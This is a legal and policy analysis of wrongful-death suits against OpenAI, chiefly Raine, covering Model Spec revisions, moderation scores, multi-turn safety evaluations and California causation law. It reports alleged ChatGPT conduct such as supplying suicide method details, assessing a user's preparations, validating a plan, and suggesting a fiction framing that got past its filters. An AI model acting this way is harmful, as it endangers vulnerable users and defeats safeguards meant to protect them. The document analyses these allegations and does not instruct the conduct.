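OpenAI published the first *Model Spec* on 8 May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o. The *Model Spec* (2024) says that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm", and includes an example of refusing to give advice on suicide. A separate passage on mental health says the assistant should give users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and offer crisis resources, and should not "change or quit the conversation".

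According to the Raines, this made staying engaged the main instruction and the ban on enabling self-harm a secondary one. But the document ranks the ban higher. It lists the ban among its rules, which developers and users cannot override, and the passage on staying engaged among its defaults, which they can. That passage also refers readers to the rule.

The Raines also call the two instructions an unresolvable contradiction. In principle they are compatible, since a person can refuse to discuss methods and still talk about what is wrong. But telling the model never to leave the conversation is risky, because with every further message it might stop refusing. OpenAI conceded on 26 August 2025, in a passage the amended complaint quotes, that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. It wrote that ChatGPT might correctly mention a hotline at first but, after many messages,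 give an answer that goes against those safeguards.

The dates also complicate the Raines' account. OpenAI wrote in May 2024 that it had not yet used the Model Spec in its current form, though parts drew on documents it had already used in training. GPT-4o therefore can't have learned its launch behavior from the published text. If OpenAI had adopted the approach in earlier training, the change came before May 2024, which would fit Alice's exchange in March.

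### February 2025: was self-harm still prohibited?

The second alleged removal came on 12 February 2025, about two months before Adam's death. The Raines say OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of "disallowed content" and moved them to a section called "Take extra care in risky situations", where the model only had to "try to prevent imminent real-world harm".

OpenAI moved the subject to a section with an entry headed "Do not encourage self-harm", which repeats the 2024 sentence word for word. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives this entry platform-level authority, so developers and users still couldn't override it. In the entry's example, a user asks a short, direct question about suicide methods. In the approved reply, the assistant says it can't help with that, gives a crisis line, and offers to listen. OpenAI marks a reply that starts to list common methods as a violation.

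*News Alert* says that OpenAI "downgraded" the prohibition to an instruction to take care and try to prevent imminent harm, and that ChatGPT was then free to help as long as death wasn't happening at that very moment. This misreads the document, which bans enabling self-harm no matter how soon the harm might come. The passage on imminent harm is a separate entry that gives the model an additional duty.

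Unlike the summary, the amended complaint acknowledges that the ban remained. It alleges that OpenAI knew the ban was ineffective because the model's safeguards deteriorated over long conversations. That is a serious allegation, but it is different from alleging that OpenAI removed a safeguard. To prove it, the Raines would need evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew before April 2025, but the admission they quote dates from August 2025.

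There was also a reason to move self-harm that was unrelated to engagement. The 2024 version grouped it with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons under "information hazards". *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on that version, recommended splitting the rule in two because one half needed to be much harder to get around than the other, and the February revision did roughly that. The Raines could fairly answer that if self-harm was the half that needed less protection, separating it still lowered its priority.

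Detailed instructions for suicide may have stayed in the disallowed category. In the February version, information hazards include detailed, actionable steps for activities that "could harm people or property", with no exception for informational or historical questions. Read naturally, this covers instructions for suicide. The treatment of general facts is less clear. When information has both legitimate and harmful uses, OpenAI asks for a neutral, factual answer without step-by-step detail, and it never defines "enable". A nurse who asks how a certain kind of poisoning develops could get different answers depending on which passage the model's training had emphasized.

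The Raines also point to how Adam's use of ChatGPT changed after the revision. According to *News Alert*, he went from a few dozen chats a day in January to 300 a day in April, and the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6 percent to 17 percent. But according to the complaint, ChatGPT gave technical answers about methods in January, before the revision. Someone whose crisis is getting worse may also write more, and more about suicide, regardless of the rules. OpenAI stated in February that the models in use did not yet fully reflect the new text, so a sudden change on the date of the revision would be surprising.

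### What the February text did change

OpenAI strengthened the instruction not to change or quit the conversation, replacing "should not" with "should never." It also expanded its guidance on tone, saying the assistant should begin by acknowledging the user's feelings, praise signs of strength, and help the user explore the experience instead of trying to fix it. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described the document's general aim as empowering users and developers while preventing serious harm.

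The Raines reduce the new guidance to three steps: acknowledge the emotion, reassure, and keep the person engaged. They argue that ChatGPT followed these steps when it offered to help Adam write to his parents. The offer does resemble the steps, but the same passage also includes instructions not to normalize harmful behavior or pretend to know what the user is going through. Telling a 16-year-old that the timing of his death made complete sense breaks the first of these instructions. In training, the model quite possibly learned the warmth better than the limits on it, and internal test results might show whether it did.

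The examples suggest why OpenAI wanted the model to stay in the conversation. In one, a user says they might kill themselves, and OpenAI marks two replies as violations, one that changes the subject and one that tells the user to find a therapist and recites a hotline number. Someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts could easily take either reply as a rejection. But the February passage was evidently written for a single reply. It doesn't explain how the model's response should change after the hundredth message, or after a user reports an attempt. This omission supports the Raines' case better than the supposed removal of the ban does.

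The document also discouraged the model from raising an alarm itself. In an example about a stranger outside a user's home, the approved reply tells the user to call emergency services. If the assistant instead says it is contacting the police, OpenAI marks the reply as a violation for "overstepping". If ChatGPT assured Joshua Enneking that police would be alerted, as his mother's lawyers allege, it went against the spirit of that example. The example also suggests that OpenAI chose not to have the model itself send alerts.

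None of these passages on suicide makes a distinction by age. A 16-year-old and a 48-year-old came under the same instructions.

OpenAI issued another version of its *Model Spec* (2025) on 11 April 2025, the day Adam died. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their makers' published rules, also lists an April update. The new version did not change the wording on self-harm and mental health.

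### Good intentions and copyright

The amended complaint describes a second contradiction. It alleges that the Model Spec told ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests, but also to "assume best intentions" and never ask users to clarify their intent. By this account, ChatGPT had to refuse requests about suicide but could not ask users whether that was what their requests were about. The Raines blame this contradiction on the rush to launch GPT-4o in May 2024.

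The 2024 text doesn't fit this, because it tells the assistant to ask clarifying questions when a request is very unclear. The ban on asking about intent appears in the February 2025 version, nine months after the launch, in an entry on illicit behavior. That entry applies only if no other rule already disallows the request. Specific limits, including the one on self-harm, also override the instruction to assume good intentions.

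The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT was programmed to ignore accumulated evidence and presume innocence again in each exchange. The February text contains nearly the opposite instruction, which is to consider context, including "user history if available". If the model had access to Adam's earlier disclosures when it accepted his explanation about a character, it was not following that instruction.

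The Raines have a stronger argument about another passage. OpenAI accepts that the assistant may refuse to give information when a user asks for it one way, but provide it when the user asks another way. In OpenAI's example, the assistant should not help a thief shoplift, but it can describe common shoplifting tricks to someone who says they run a shop, even though that person might be a thief. OpenAI calls any resulting abuse "human misuse" and says it may act against the user's account. This works tolerably well for shoplifting, but in a suicide the person who misuses the answer is also the person harmed, so closing the account afterwards protects nobody.

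The Raines' comparison with copyright also has both weak and strong points. In their example of ChatGPT cutting off a copyright request, it only refuses to supply the full text of a book and does not end the conversation. The February document has platform-level rules for both copyright and suicide, each with an example of a refusal, and the rules as written were about equally strict.

The Raines' example about images is better evidence. When Adam asked for a picture of a famous public figure, ChatGPT said it couldn't generate one because the request didn't comply with its content policy. The Raines also quote OpenAI's explanation to a federal court, in a copyright case in June 2025, that its models learn to stop and give no answer even where they could. Together these suggest that OpenAI could block whole categories of output when it chose to. That helps the Raines argue that a safer design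 was feasible, but they would still have to show that such a block would work for suicide. This may be harder than blocking copied books, which can be compared with the originals, because a dangerous answer about suicide may consist of ordinary facts that a worried parent also needs.

### What the moderation scores show

OpenAI's system allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April.

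By these figures, 196 of the flags, slightly more than half, had a confidence of 50 percent or less. Such a low threshold is sensible for a program meant to catch faint signs, but it would be a poor trigger for calling the police because it would raise many false alarms. The 23 high-confidence messages are harder for OpenAI to explain, as is the trend, which a system that looked at each message separately would miss.

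The number of flags is also hard to reconcile with the family's other figures. If 17 percent of 300 chats a day contained self-harm language in April, that is about 50 a day, far more than 20 or so flags a week. The two counts may measure different things, for example if one includes ChatGPT's replies. Otherwise, the moderation classifier missed most of the relevant messages.

It is also unclear who had these numbers and when. The complaint presents them as records of what OpenAI's systems detected in real time, but it attributes at least one score to the Moderation API, which outside developers can also use. If the lawyers produced some of the scores after Adam's death, those scores would show what OpenAI could have detected, but would not prove that anyone there knew.

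OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, from August 2025, lists blocking among the company's automatic safeguards, with stronger protections for minors and people who are not logged in. OpenAI also blocks images of self-harm that its models generate, but this would not affect photographs that users upload. The company says that the logic for referring users to crisis lines is instead "built into model behavior". ChatGPT could therefore give Adam a hotline number without any score, and a high score did not by itself make the next reply more careful.

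The Raines say that the classifier scored Adam's last photograph at 0 percent for self-harm risk. A program judging a picture alone may rate it harmless if it shows no injury, and the danger lay in what Adam had been writing for months. The language model had that context. Its reply, as the complaint quotes it, identified what the picture was for, yet the model continued the technical discussion.

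The complaint also cites OpenAI's statement that the tool detects self-harm content with up to 99.8 percent accuracy. This figure means little unless we know how common such content was in the test. If one in a thousand test messages concerned self-harm, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.9 percent accurate.

### Did GPT-4o fail in long conversations?

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 100 percent on self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests and 73.5 percent in multi-turn tests. The Raines infer from these scores that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with isolated questions.

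The card's two sets of tests differ in difficulty as well as length. The older set had become too easy to show differences between recent models, so OpenAI designed the newer one to be harder, using conversations that resemble real use, and said to expect lower scores. The 26.5-point drop therefore reflects both longer and more difficult conversations, and the card doesn't include enough information to separate the two effects. To measure the effect of length alone, OpenAI would have to test the same requests at the start of a conversation and again after many messages.

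The complaint calls the scores a success rate for "identifying" self-harm instructions, but they measure how often a grading model found no unsafe output. A score of 73.5 percent therefore means that roughly one test conversation in four produced something unsafe. That is a bad result, but the test cases were chosen to be difficult, so it doesn't mean that one in four real conversations went wrong. A later card, OpenAI's *GPT-5 sensitive conversations*, gives GPT-5 a score of 80.5 percent in this category for August 2025 and warns that such error rates do not represent average traffic.

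OpenAI says its comparison figures for models still in use come from their latest versions. The GPT-4o that scored 73.5 percent was therefore probably the summer 2025 version, after several updates, and may have behaved better or worse than the one Adam used that spring. The card also doesn't describe the tests OpenAI ran before May 2024. The Raines may be right that these were mostly single questions, but they will need internal records to prove it. OpenAI's own statement of 26 August is better evidence than the two scores for the narrower point that safeguards weaken as a conversation grows.

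The *Nelson* suit, over a death by overdose, alleges that an earlier model refused requests that a later one answered. If the requests were alike, this would be more direct evidence of a weakened safeguard than any change in the Model Spec, because it concerns what ChatGPT did. But a single pair of answers could differ by chance or because of what the user had written beforehand, and questions about drugs may come under different rules from questions about suicide. OpenAI could test the claim by running the same conversations through both models many times, if it still has the versions that were in use.

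## Can a company be held responsible for a user's suicide?

Even if the Raines prove that OpenAI loosened its rules, they must still connect the looser rules to Adam's death. For the negligence claims, they must also show that OpenAI owed him a duty of care. According to the defense-side article from Mondaq, companies will likely contest duty and causation if the First Amendment and Section 230 do not protect them. California courts developed most of the law on both questions in cases about people who harassed, injured or counseled someone who later died by suicide. It isn't obvious which of those people a chatbot company most resembles.

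### OpenAI's answer and the family's reply

OpenAI answered the suit on 25 November 2025. Metz reports in *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen's death* that the company called Adam's death a tragedy but said his full chat history shows that it was "not caused by ChatGPT". In their petition, published with the order of the Superior Court of California, the families predict that OpenAI will raise the same defenses in all eight cases, so the adults' families can probably expect a similar answer.

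In its defense, OpenAI says ChatGPT referred Adam to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times. Adam's parents reply that ChatGPT went on giving him what he asked for. The referrals are decent evidence that OpenAI took some care, but weaker evidence on causation. If a jury believes ChatGPT also assessed Adam's preparations in the last exchange, it would have to decide what effect that reply had, despite the earlier referrals.

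OpenAI also says Adam's risk factors predated ChatGPT by years. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports the company's claim that Adam told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began when he was 11, and that a higher dose of a medicine had made his depression worse. The Raines don't have to show that their son was well before he used ChatGPT, because a defendant can be liable for making an existing danger worse.

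OpenAI adds in its filing that Adam said he had repeatedly asked people for help and been ignored. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else". The Raines can point to the exchange in which ChatGPT allegedly urged Adam not to leave something out where his family might notice it. If a jury accepts that account, OpenAI will have trouble blaming his isolation entirely on other people.

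OpenAI's defense that Adam misused ChatGPT drew the most anger. Its terms require users to follow policies that, according to the filing quoted by PC Gamer, prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. The terms also tell users not to rely on its output as their only source of facts. Edelson replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The clause about facts seems irrelevant, since the family isn't complaining that the technical answers were inaccurate.

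The filing lists misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use and improper use together. Against a product claim, "unforeseeable" matters most, because makers have to allow for the ways people can be expected to misuse a product. OpenAI had written a rule for users who ask about suicide methods, published an example of the right reply, and built a classifier for self-harm, so it will struggle to call such questions unforeseeable. The terms also have other weaknesses as a defense, because California generally lets minors cancel their contracts and Adam's parents, who are suing partly for their own losses, were not using the account.

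OpenAI's stronger misuse argument is that Adam repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around the safety filters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The Raines answer that ChatGPT suggested the explanation that his questions were for fiction before he used it, and that he stated his real purpose in the last exchange. The full logs would help settle this, but the ones OpenAI cites are under seal.

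### When does a suicide break the chain of causation?

American courts long treated suicide almost automatically as a superseding cause, a later event that breaks the legal link between a defendant's conduct and the harm. Even if a defendant had driven someone to despair, the court would attribute the death to the person's own decision.

In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), Justice Duniway reconsidered this rule for California. Justin Tate's widow and children alleged that the defendants had threatened and accused him in front of friends, relatives and business associates until he became mentally disturbed and died by suicide. Duniway thought the older decisions owed much to English common law, which treated suicide as a felony and confiscated the dead person's property. Suicide had never been a crime in California, so his court felt free to adopt different rules.

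The rules on liability for a suicide depend on what the defendant intended. Someone who means to cause serious mental or physical suffering is liable if that suffering is a substantial factor in the suicide, even if the victim chose to die and no one could have foreseen the death. A defendant who was merely careless usually isn't liable for the death unless the carelessness caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse. For this exception to apply, the victim must have been unable to decide against suicide, even if they knew what they were doing.

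*Grant v. F. P. Lathrop Constr. Co* (Elkington, 1978) interpreted the exception broadly. Jerry LeFlore, a roofer, fell from a building that had no railings or lifelines, lost the use of his legs, and died by suicide about 17 months later. A psychiatrist testified that he had made a "conscious choice". The court still held that the jury could infer an uncontrollable impulse from evidence about his mental state after the fall, and that his family didn't have to prove insanity separately. The jury had assigned 75 percent of the responsibility to the general contractor, 25 percent to LeFlore's employer, and none to LeFlore.

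In *Grant*, a conscious choice did not defeat the claim. This helps the Raines, because Adam planned for weeks and at one point named a date months away, which sounds more like a decision than an impulse. But the psychiatrist in *Grant* relied partly on knowing of no psychiatric problems before LeFlore's accident, which shows why OpenAI stresses Adam's history. If Adam had been suicidal for years, his parents must show that ChatGPT made his condition so much worse that he could no longer resist, and neither opinion explains how much worsening is enough.

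The exception fits the adult cases that allege delusions better, such as Joe Ceccanti's and Stein-Erik Soelberg's. This may be why the petition attributes even Adam's death to an "AI-related delusional disorder", a phrase that closely matches what a family must prove under *Tate*. Predisposition is still a problem. The complaint in Soelberg's case, as quoted by Legal Newsline, describes him as "more than ready to believe" in the delusional world that ChatGPT allegedly expanded.

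Mathias Habib reportedly had no history of mental illness, which removes OpenAI's argument about earlier risk, but someone persuaded by philosophical conversations has not obviously lost the power to choose. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. That suggests an intense preoccupation, but the family would probably need medical evidence to show that it became an uncontrollable impulse.

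Duniway did not decide whether a careless defendant could be liable for a truly voluntary suicide that was reasonably foreseeable, because nobody in *Tate* had alleged facts that raised the question. The Raines have alleged such facts, and these suits may force a court to answer it. Their complaint calls Adam's death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, and Adam had typed his intentions into the product many times. Duniway noted that a third party's foreseeable act does not normally excuse the original wrongdoer, and he thought it arguable that the same should hold for a foreseeable act by the person who died. If a court agreed, the families would no longer need to prove an uncontrollable impulse, and OpenAI could not defeat a negligence claim just by showing that an adult's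 suicide was voluntary.

It is also unclear how *Tate* applies to strict liability. California did not adopt strict liability for defective products until 1963, so Duniway was writing only about intent and negligence. OpenAI will presumably argue that a voluntary suicide breaks the chain of causation under any type of claim. The families can answer that the missing safeguards were meant to prevent foreseeable self-harm, so that harm should not excuse the company for leaving them out.

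### Is a chatbot like a counselor who failed to act?

Kenneth Nally died by suicide in 1979 at age 24. He had discussed his problems with pastors at a large Los Angeles church, and after an earlier attempt he told two of them he was sorry it had failed. They told no one. His parents sued, and a lower appeals court held that counselors who are not licensed therapists must refer suicidal people to someone qualified to help. Chief Justice Lucas (1988) rejected that duty in *Nally v. Grace Community Church*.

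California law does not usually require people to protect others from harm unless they have a special relationship, such as a hospital's with a patient on its psychiatric ward. Knowing about the danger is not enough to create one. Lucas also worried that a duty to refer would keep people from seeking counseling, because they might fear that a private disclosure would lead to involuntary commitment. He thought the pastors' connection to the death was tenuous, since they had encouraged Nally to cooperate with his doctors, and five physicians and a psychiatrist had examined him in the weeks after his attempt.

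Lucas is OpenAI's best precedent against the claim that ChatGPT should have alerted someone. It endorsed an earlier decision that even a psychiatrist treating an outpatient has no duty to tell the family about suicidal tendencies, partly because such a duty could inhibit treatment. If a court required OpenAI to report a 26-year-old user to the police, it would be asking more of a chatbot company than of the user's psychiatrist. Joshua Enneking's mother can partly avoid this objection because she relies on a specific assurance that help would come.

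In November 2026, in suits over a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI argued that it should not share psychotherapists' duty to warn the authorities about credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). Even if OpenAI loses that argument, the ruling would not necessarily help the families of people who died by suicide, because the California duty that Lucas described covers danger to others, not to the patient.

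*Nally* is much less useful to OpenAI when the allegation is that ChatGPT supplied method information or praised a plan. The parents in that case mainly complained that the pastors had not done enough. They also alleged that the church had discouraged professional help and that its teaching had made suicide seem acceptable, but the evidence at trial did not support those claims. When a company's product gives a suicidal user instructions, helps with a note or validates a plan, the issue is the company's own conduct, and people generally have to take ordinary care not to injure others through their actions. Of the four kinds of conduct alleged in these suits, only continuing the conversation without alerting anyone closely resembles the facts in *Nally*.

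OpenAI could reply that answering a factual question is not much like injuring someone. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, reported that the company made a similar argument to a federal court in Florida, saying that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information. The argument is quite persuasive for a general fact that a library would also provide. It is weaker for the most serious replies alleged in *Raine*, because assessing one user's preparations is closer to giving advice. The Florida argument also relies on a crime by someone else, and suicide is not a crime in California.

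Lucas's policy reasons apply only partly to OpenAI. He did not want to discourage "voluntary, noncommercial and noncustodial" help, but ChatGPT is a commercial product, and Adam paid for a subscription. The concern about frightening people away from seeking help does apply, since some adults probably tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts because they believe it won't call anyone.

Lucas left open the possibility of liability for counselors who present themselves as professionals, but that exception may be narrow. In a separate opinion, Justice Kaufman pointed out that the church had told its counselors in its own guide that they could handle suicidal tendencies, but the majority still found no duty. A few warm remarks from ChatGPT about being there for a user may therefore not be enough to create one either.

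Kaufman would have recognized a minimal duty to know the limits of one's competence and to advise a suicidal person to get medical care. He based it on the trust and dependence between a counselor and a vulnerable person, and several of the families, including the Shamblins, allege the same kind of dependence. But Kaufman also thought the pastors had fulfilled this duty, and OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT did too, since by the company's own count it advised Adam to get help more than 100 times. The families would have to argue that advice to get help loses its value when the same product then talks the person out of seeking it, as Kristie Carrier alleges ChatGPT did with crisis lines.

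### What if the same information was a web search away?

OpenAI said in its filing that Adam also looked for information about suicide from other sources, according to PC Gamer. The company's best causation argument about method information may be that a refusal by ChatGPT would not have changed the outcome. Under California's substantial-factor test, conduct does not normally count as a cause if the same harm would have happened without it, so a jury would have to decide what the user would have done if ChatGPT had refused.

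Some invented numbers show what the argument requires. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the user would have searched the web, an 80 percent chance that the search would have turned up equally usable information, and a 60 percent chance that, having found it, the user would still have died. Multiplied together, these give:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.43

On these figures, the death probably would not have happened without the chatbot's answer, even though the information was easy to find. If the last figure is 80 percent instead, the probability that the death would have happened anyway is 0.58, and a claim based only on method information fails. Proof that the information was available elsewhere supports only the 80 percent chance that the user would have found it. The user's state of mind matters just as much and is much harder to prove. Research on whether restricting method information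 saves lives across a population can inform the estimate but can't settle it for one person.

The chatbot's reply should be compared with a careful reply, not with silence. If a well-designed chatbot would have declined and talked with the user about what was wrong, the user might never have opened a search engine, or might have opened it in a different frame of mind. Whether the information was available elsewhere also matters more for some replies than for others.

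| What the chatbot does | Could a web search have replaced it? | What causation depends on |
|---|---|---|
| States a general fact to an adult who shows no sign of distress | Yes | Little suggests the answer mattered, and giving it was probably not careless |
| Gives instructions to a user who has disclosed a plan | Often | Whether the user would have kept looking and still acted |
| Assesses a user's own preparations from a photograph | Not in the same way | Whether the assessment removed a doubt or an obstacle |
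| Gives no method information but encourages the user for hours | No | Whether the encouragement affected a decision the user might have made anyway |
| Refuses and offers help but alerts nobody | No | Whether someone would have acted in time, if there was a duty to alert |

Several rows of the table apply to Adam's case. OpenAI can argue that he would have got from another source the technical information he received before his first reported attempt. The Raines can answer that he had other sources but kept returning to ChatGPT, which suggests that it offered something the others did not. ChatGPT assessed his photograph and told him that the timing of his death made sense, which a search page would not have done.

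Courts have held saloonkeepers liable for a customer's suicide even where drink was neither its sole nor its principal cause, in cases cited by Duniway. Those cases were brought under laws that made saloonkeepers answerable to a customer's family. The laws created a special duty, however, and no statute so far does the same for chatbots in such plain terms.

The families have better evidence of what was said than the Nallys had, because chat logs preserve the exact words the user received. The Nallys tried to prove what a pastor had told their son with a recording of a class the pastor taught 18 months after the death, but the trial judge excluded it. OpenAI could raise a similar objection to tests of GPT-4o run months after Adam died, since the model had changed by then.

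### Deliberately aiding or encouraging a suicide

The suicide statute behind the negligence per se claims is California Penal Code section 401(a), which makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide, whatever the age of the person who dies. Plaintiffs have kept relying on it since the four death suits of November 2025. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) lists deliberate aid and encouragement of suicide among the claims in three suits, including the Habibs'.

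The jury instructions in *Grant* required jurors to treat a violation of a workplace safety order as negligence if it caused the injury, unless the contractor proved that it had acted as a reasonable person trying to comply would have. Similarly, a family that proved OpenAI violated section 401(a) would avoid much of the argument over what a careful AI company does, but would still have to prove that the violation caused the death.

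Proving that anyone acted "deliberately" is hard. Software can't be guilty of a felony, so the families must show that a person or a company had the necessary state of mind. The Raines rely on automatic flags and product decisions, and have not publicly identified an employee who read Adam's messages and wanted him encouraged. OpenAI told its chatbot to stay in conversations about suicide, but also banned it from encouraging self-harm. The Raines allege that OpenAI wanted to keep users talking, which is also hard to reconcile with wanting them to die.

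The families' best chance is probably to prove that managers knew GPT-4o was giving instructions to suicidal users and decided to leave it running. If internal records showed this, a jury could easily call it reckless. It would still be a big step to say that the managers deliberately encouraged a particular person's suicide, or even that they "advised" someone whose name they did not know.

It is also awkward to prove carelessness with a crime that requires deliberate conduct. A family that could prove OpenAI meant to cause serious suffering would hardly need a negligence claim, because under *Tate* that intention prevents the suicide from being a superseding cause. This gives the Raines a reason beyond punitive damages to accuse OpenAI of intentional misconduct, as they did in October 2025. That accusation is probably not enough, because Duniway said his rule for intentional harm does not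 apply when someone acts intentionally but without intending to injure. A company that knowingly cut its safety testing to launch sooner would seem to fit that description.

Lucas later described *Tate* more loosely, as allowing a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress when outrageous conduct was a substantial factor in a suicide. Such a claim can rest on reckless disregard of the probability of causing distress, which would be much easier to prove against a company than a wish to cause suffering. Megan Garcia included this claim in her Florida suit, but the Raines did not include it among their original seven.

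### Can a company blame the AI?

Assembly Bill 316, a California law in force since 1 January 2026, prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Without the law, a defendant might argue that a language model's harmful reply was the machine's own act because no employee wrote it.

AB 316 would change little in *Raine*. OpenAI's reported defenses are that Adam misused ChatGPT, that he was already at risk, and that ChatGPT did not cause his death. The law still lets companies present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The family would also have to prove the intent that section 401(a) requires, and OpenAI could dispute that part of their case by saying that none of its staff deliberately encouraged a suicide. Judges may struggle to tell a permitted denial of intent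 from a prohibited attempt to blame the chatbot, because a company could make either argument by saying that nobody chose the chatbot's words.

Most of the deaths in these suits happened before 2026. AB 316 added its provision to California's Civil Code, whose rules are presumed not to be retroactive unless they provide otherwise, and AB 316 does not. The families could argue that it governs what a defendant may argue at trial, so it should apply to any trial held after it took effect. OpenAI could answer that removing a defense changes the legal consequences of what it did in 2024 and 2025. If the defense was valid in those years, OpenAI probably has the better argument. But the defense's validity is doubtful, since manufacturers could not ordinarily escape liability for a defective machine by saying that it had acted by itself. For Mathias Habib, who died in April 2026 after conversations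 that began that January, retroactivity should not be an issue.

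## Is a chatbot's answer a product, speech or someone else's content?

Before a jury can decide what caused Adam Raine's death, his parents' claims must survive a dispute over how the law classifies ChatGPT's replies. If ChatGPT is a product, OpenAI can be liable for a defect even if it was careful. If the replies are protected speech, the First Amendment to the US Constitution may bar damages for them. If they count as another party's content, OpenAI may have a defense under Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that shields online services from liability for what other people post. These categories can overlap, and a judge could apply different ones to different parts of ChatGPT.

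OpenAI gave its latest answer on 18 November 2026, in suits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, by an 18-year-old who had used ChatGPT. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, reports that the company asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all 41 suits, arguing that conversations with chatbots deserve the same protection as books and video games. According to Infobae, the motion also describes ChatGPT as a dynamic online service, not a static, tangible product. The facts are quite unlike those in *Raine*, because OpenAI says that none of the shooter's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, whereas Adam told ChatGPT many times what he intended. But OpenAI could make nearly the same arguments about speech and products in the suicide cases.

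### What *Garcia* decided about design

Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in the Middle District of Florida, was the first to rule on these questions in a chatbot suicide case. In May 2025, her order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* let most of Megan Garcia's claims go ahead. Because she was ruling on motions to dismiss, she had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true.

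Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. Florida's courts follow the Restatement, a legal summary that gives examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but doesn't define "product" for this purpose. Conway acknowledged that courts generally refuse to treat words, images and ideas as products. Courts sometimes treat the means of delivering them differently. In one Florida case, a man hit by a Lyft driver blamed the company's app for distracting the driver, and the judge accepted that the app was a product because the complaint wasn't about any idea the app expressed.

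Garcia objected both to what the characters told her son about sex and suicide and to the app's design. She complained that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or screen out indecent content, and made its characters imitate human habits such as stammering. Conway held that the app was a product insofar as Garcia's claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

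This ruling is narrower than the headline version, that a court declared a chatbot to be a product. It is also hard to apply, because Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". A lawyer could say that about almost any reply. If ChatGPT praised Adam's plan, it did so because of how OpenAI trained it, which is a design choice. If that makes the praise a design defect, the exception for ideas and expressions covers very little. Otherwise, the most serious things ChatGPT allegedly told these users may fall outside product law.

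In another part of the order, Conway allowed a claim that Google was responsible as the maker of a component, the underlying language model. The defect Garcia alleged in that component was its human-like manner, so Conway apparently regarded at least some features of how a model talks as design. Applied to *Raine*, her test would probably cover ChatGPT's memory, the lack of an automatic cut-off and perhaps its habitual warmth. It is much less clear whether the test would cover the technical assessment of Adam's last photograph.

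Conway did not decide whether the app was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress because the alleged conduct was aimed at Sewell, not his mother, and involved no physical contact. In July 2025, the court refused to let the defendants appeal early, as National Law Review notes. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

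### Would the California families lose if ChatGPT is not a product?

*Garcia* does not bind Judge Schulman in San Francisco, and a court in his own state has reached the opposite conclusion on whether online services are products. In the *Social Media Cases* (2023), a large set of suits by young people who said social media had addicted them, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court decided that Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube were not products. She was ruling on the companies' demurrer, a motion arguing that a complaint fails in law even if its facts are true. She allowed a negligence claim against all the companies and a claim that Meta had fraudulently concealed risks. She rejected the other claims before her, including one for negligence per se, which the four November death suits against OpenAI also plead.

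If Schulman took the same view of ChatGPT, the Raines would lose their strict liability claims but could still try to prove that OpenAI was careless.

Kuhl also explained a rule of California procedure that helps the families. A judge can't use a demurrer to remove part of a claim. If any alleged facts would support a negligence claim, the whole claim survives, and the defendant has to attack the other allegations by a separate motion. So even if OpenAI persuades Schulman that ChatGPT's factual answers about methods were protected speech, it might still have to defend the negligence claim because of, say, how the memory feature worked.

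The social media suits show that plaintiffs can win this way. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 for designing addictive features. It argues that the state should go further and treat such features as products. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* reports that the trial judge refused in June to overturn the verdict, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff regardless of the content on it. Meta expects to win on appeal.

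The comparison with social media has limits. A jury can imagine the same endless feed filled with harmless videos and ask whether the scrolling itself did damage. It is hard to separate the design from the words in this way for Adam's last exchange, because the exchange could not exist without ChatGPT's sentences. The families' design arguments are strongest for features that a jury can judge separately from any particular sentence, such as age checks, alerts, memory and a cut-off.

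A judge could also consider ChatGPT one function at a time. According to the National Law Review article, a federal court in California has done this in parallel social media suits, asking whether each feature the plaintiffs challenge resembles a product. That approach seems sensible for ChatGPT, which is partly an account system with settings and partly a source of text.

Vandana Joshi, who is suing OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, points out that OpenAI itself has called ChatGPT a product (Rinkerman, 2026, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*). This probably shouldn't count for much, since banks also call their savings accounts products. OpenAI rejects the label in the Florida suits, and in late November it renewed its request to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

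### Is the output speech?

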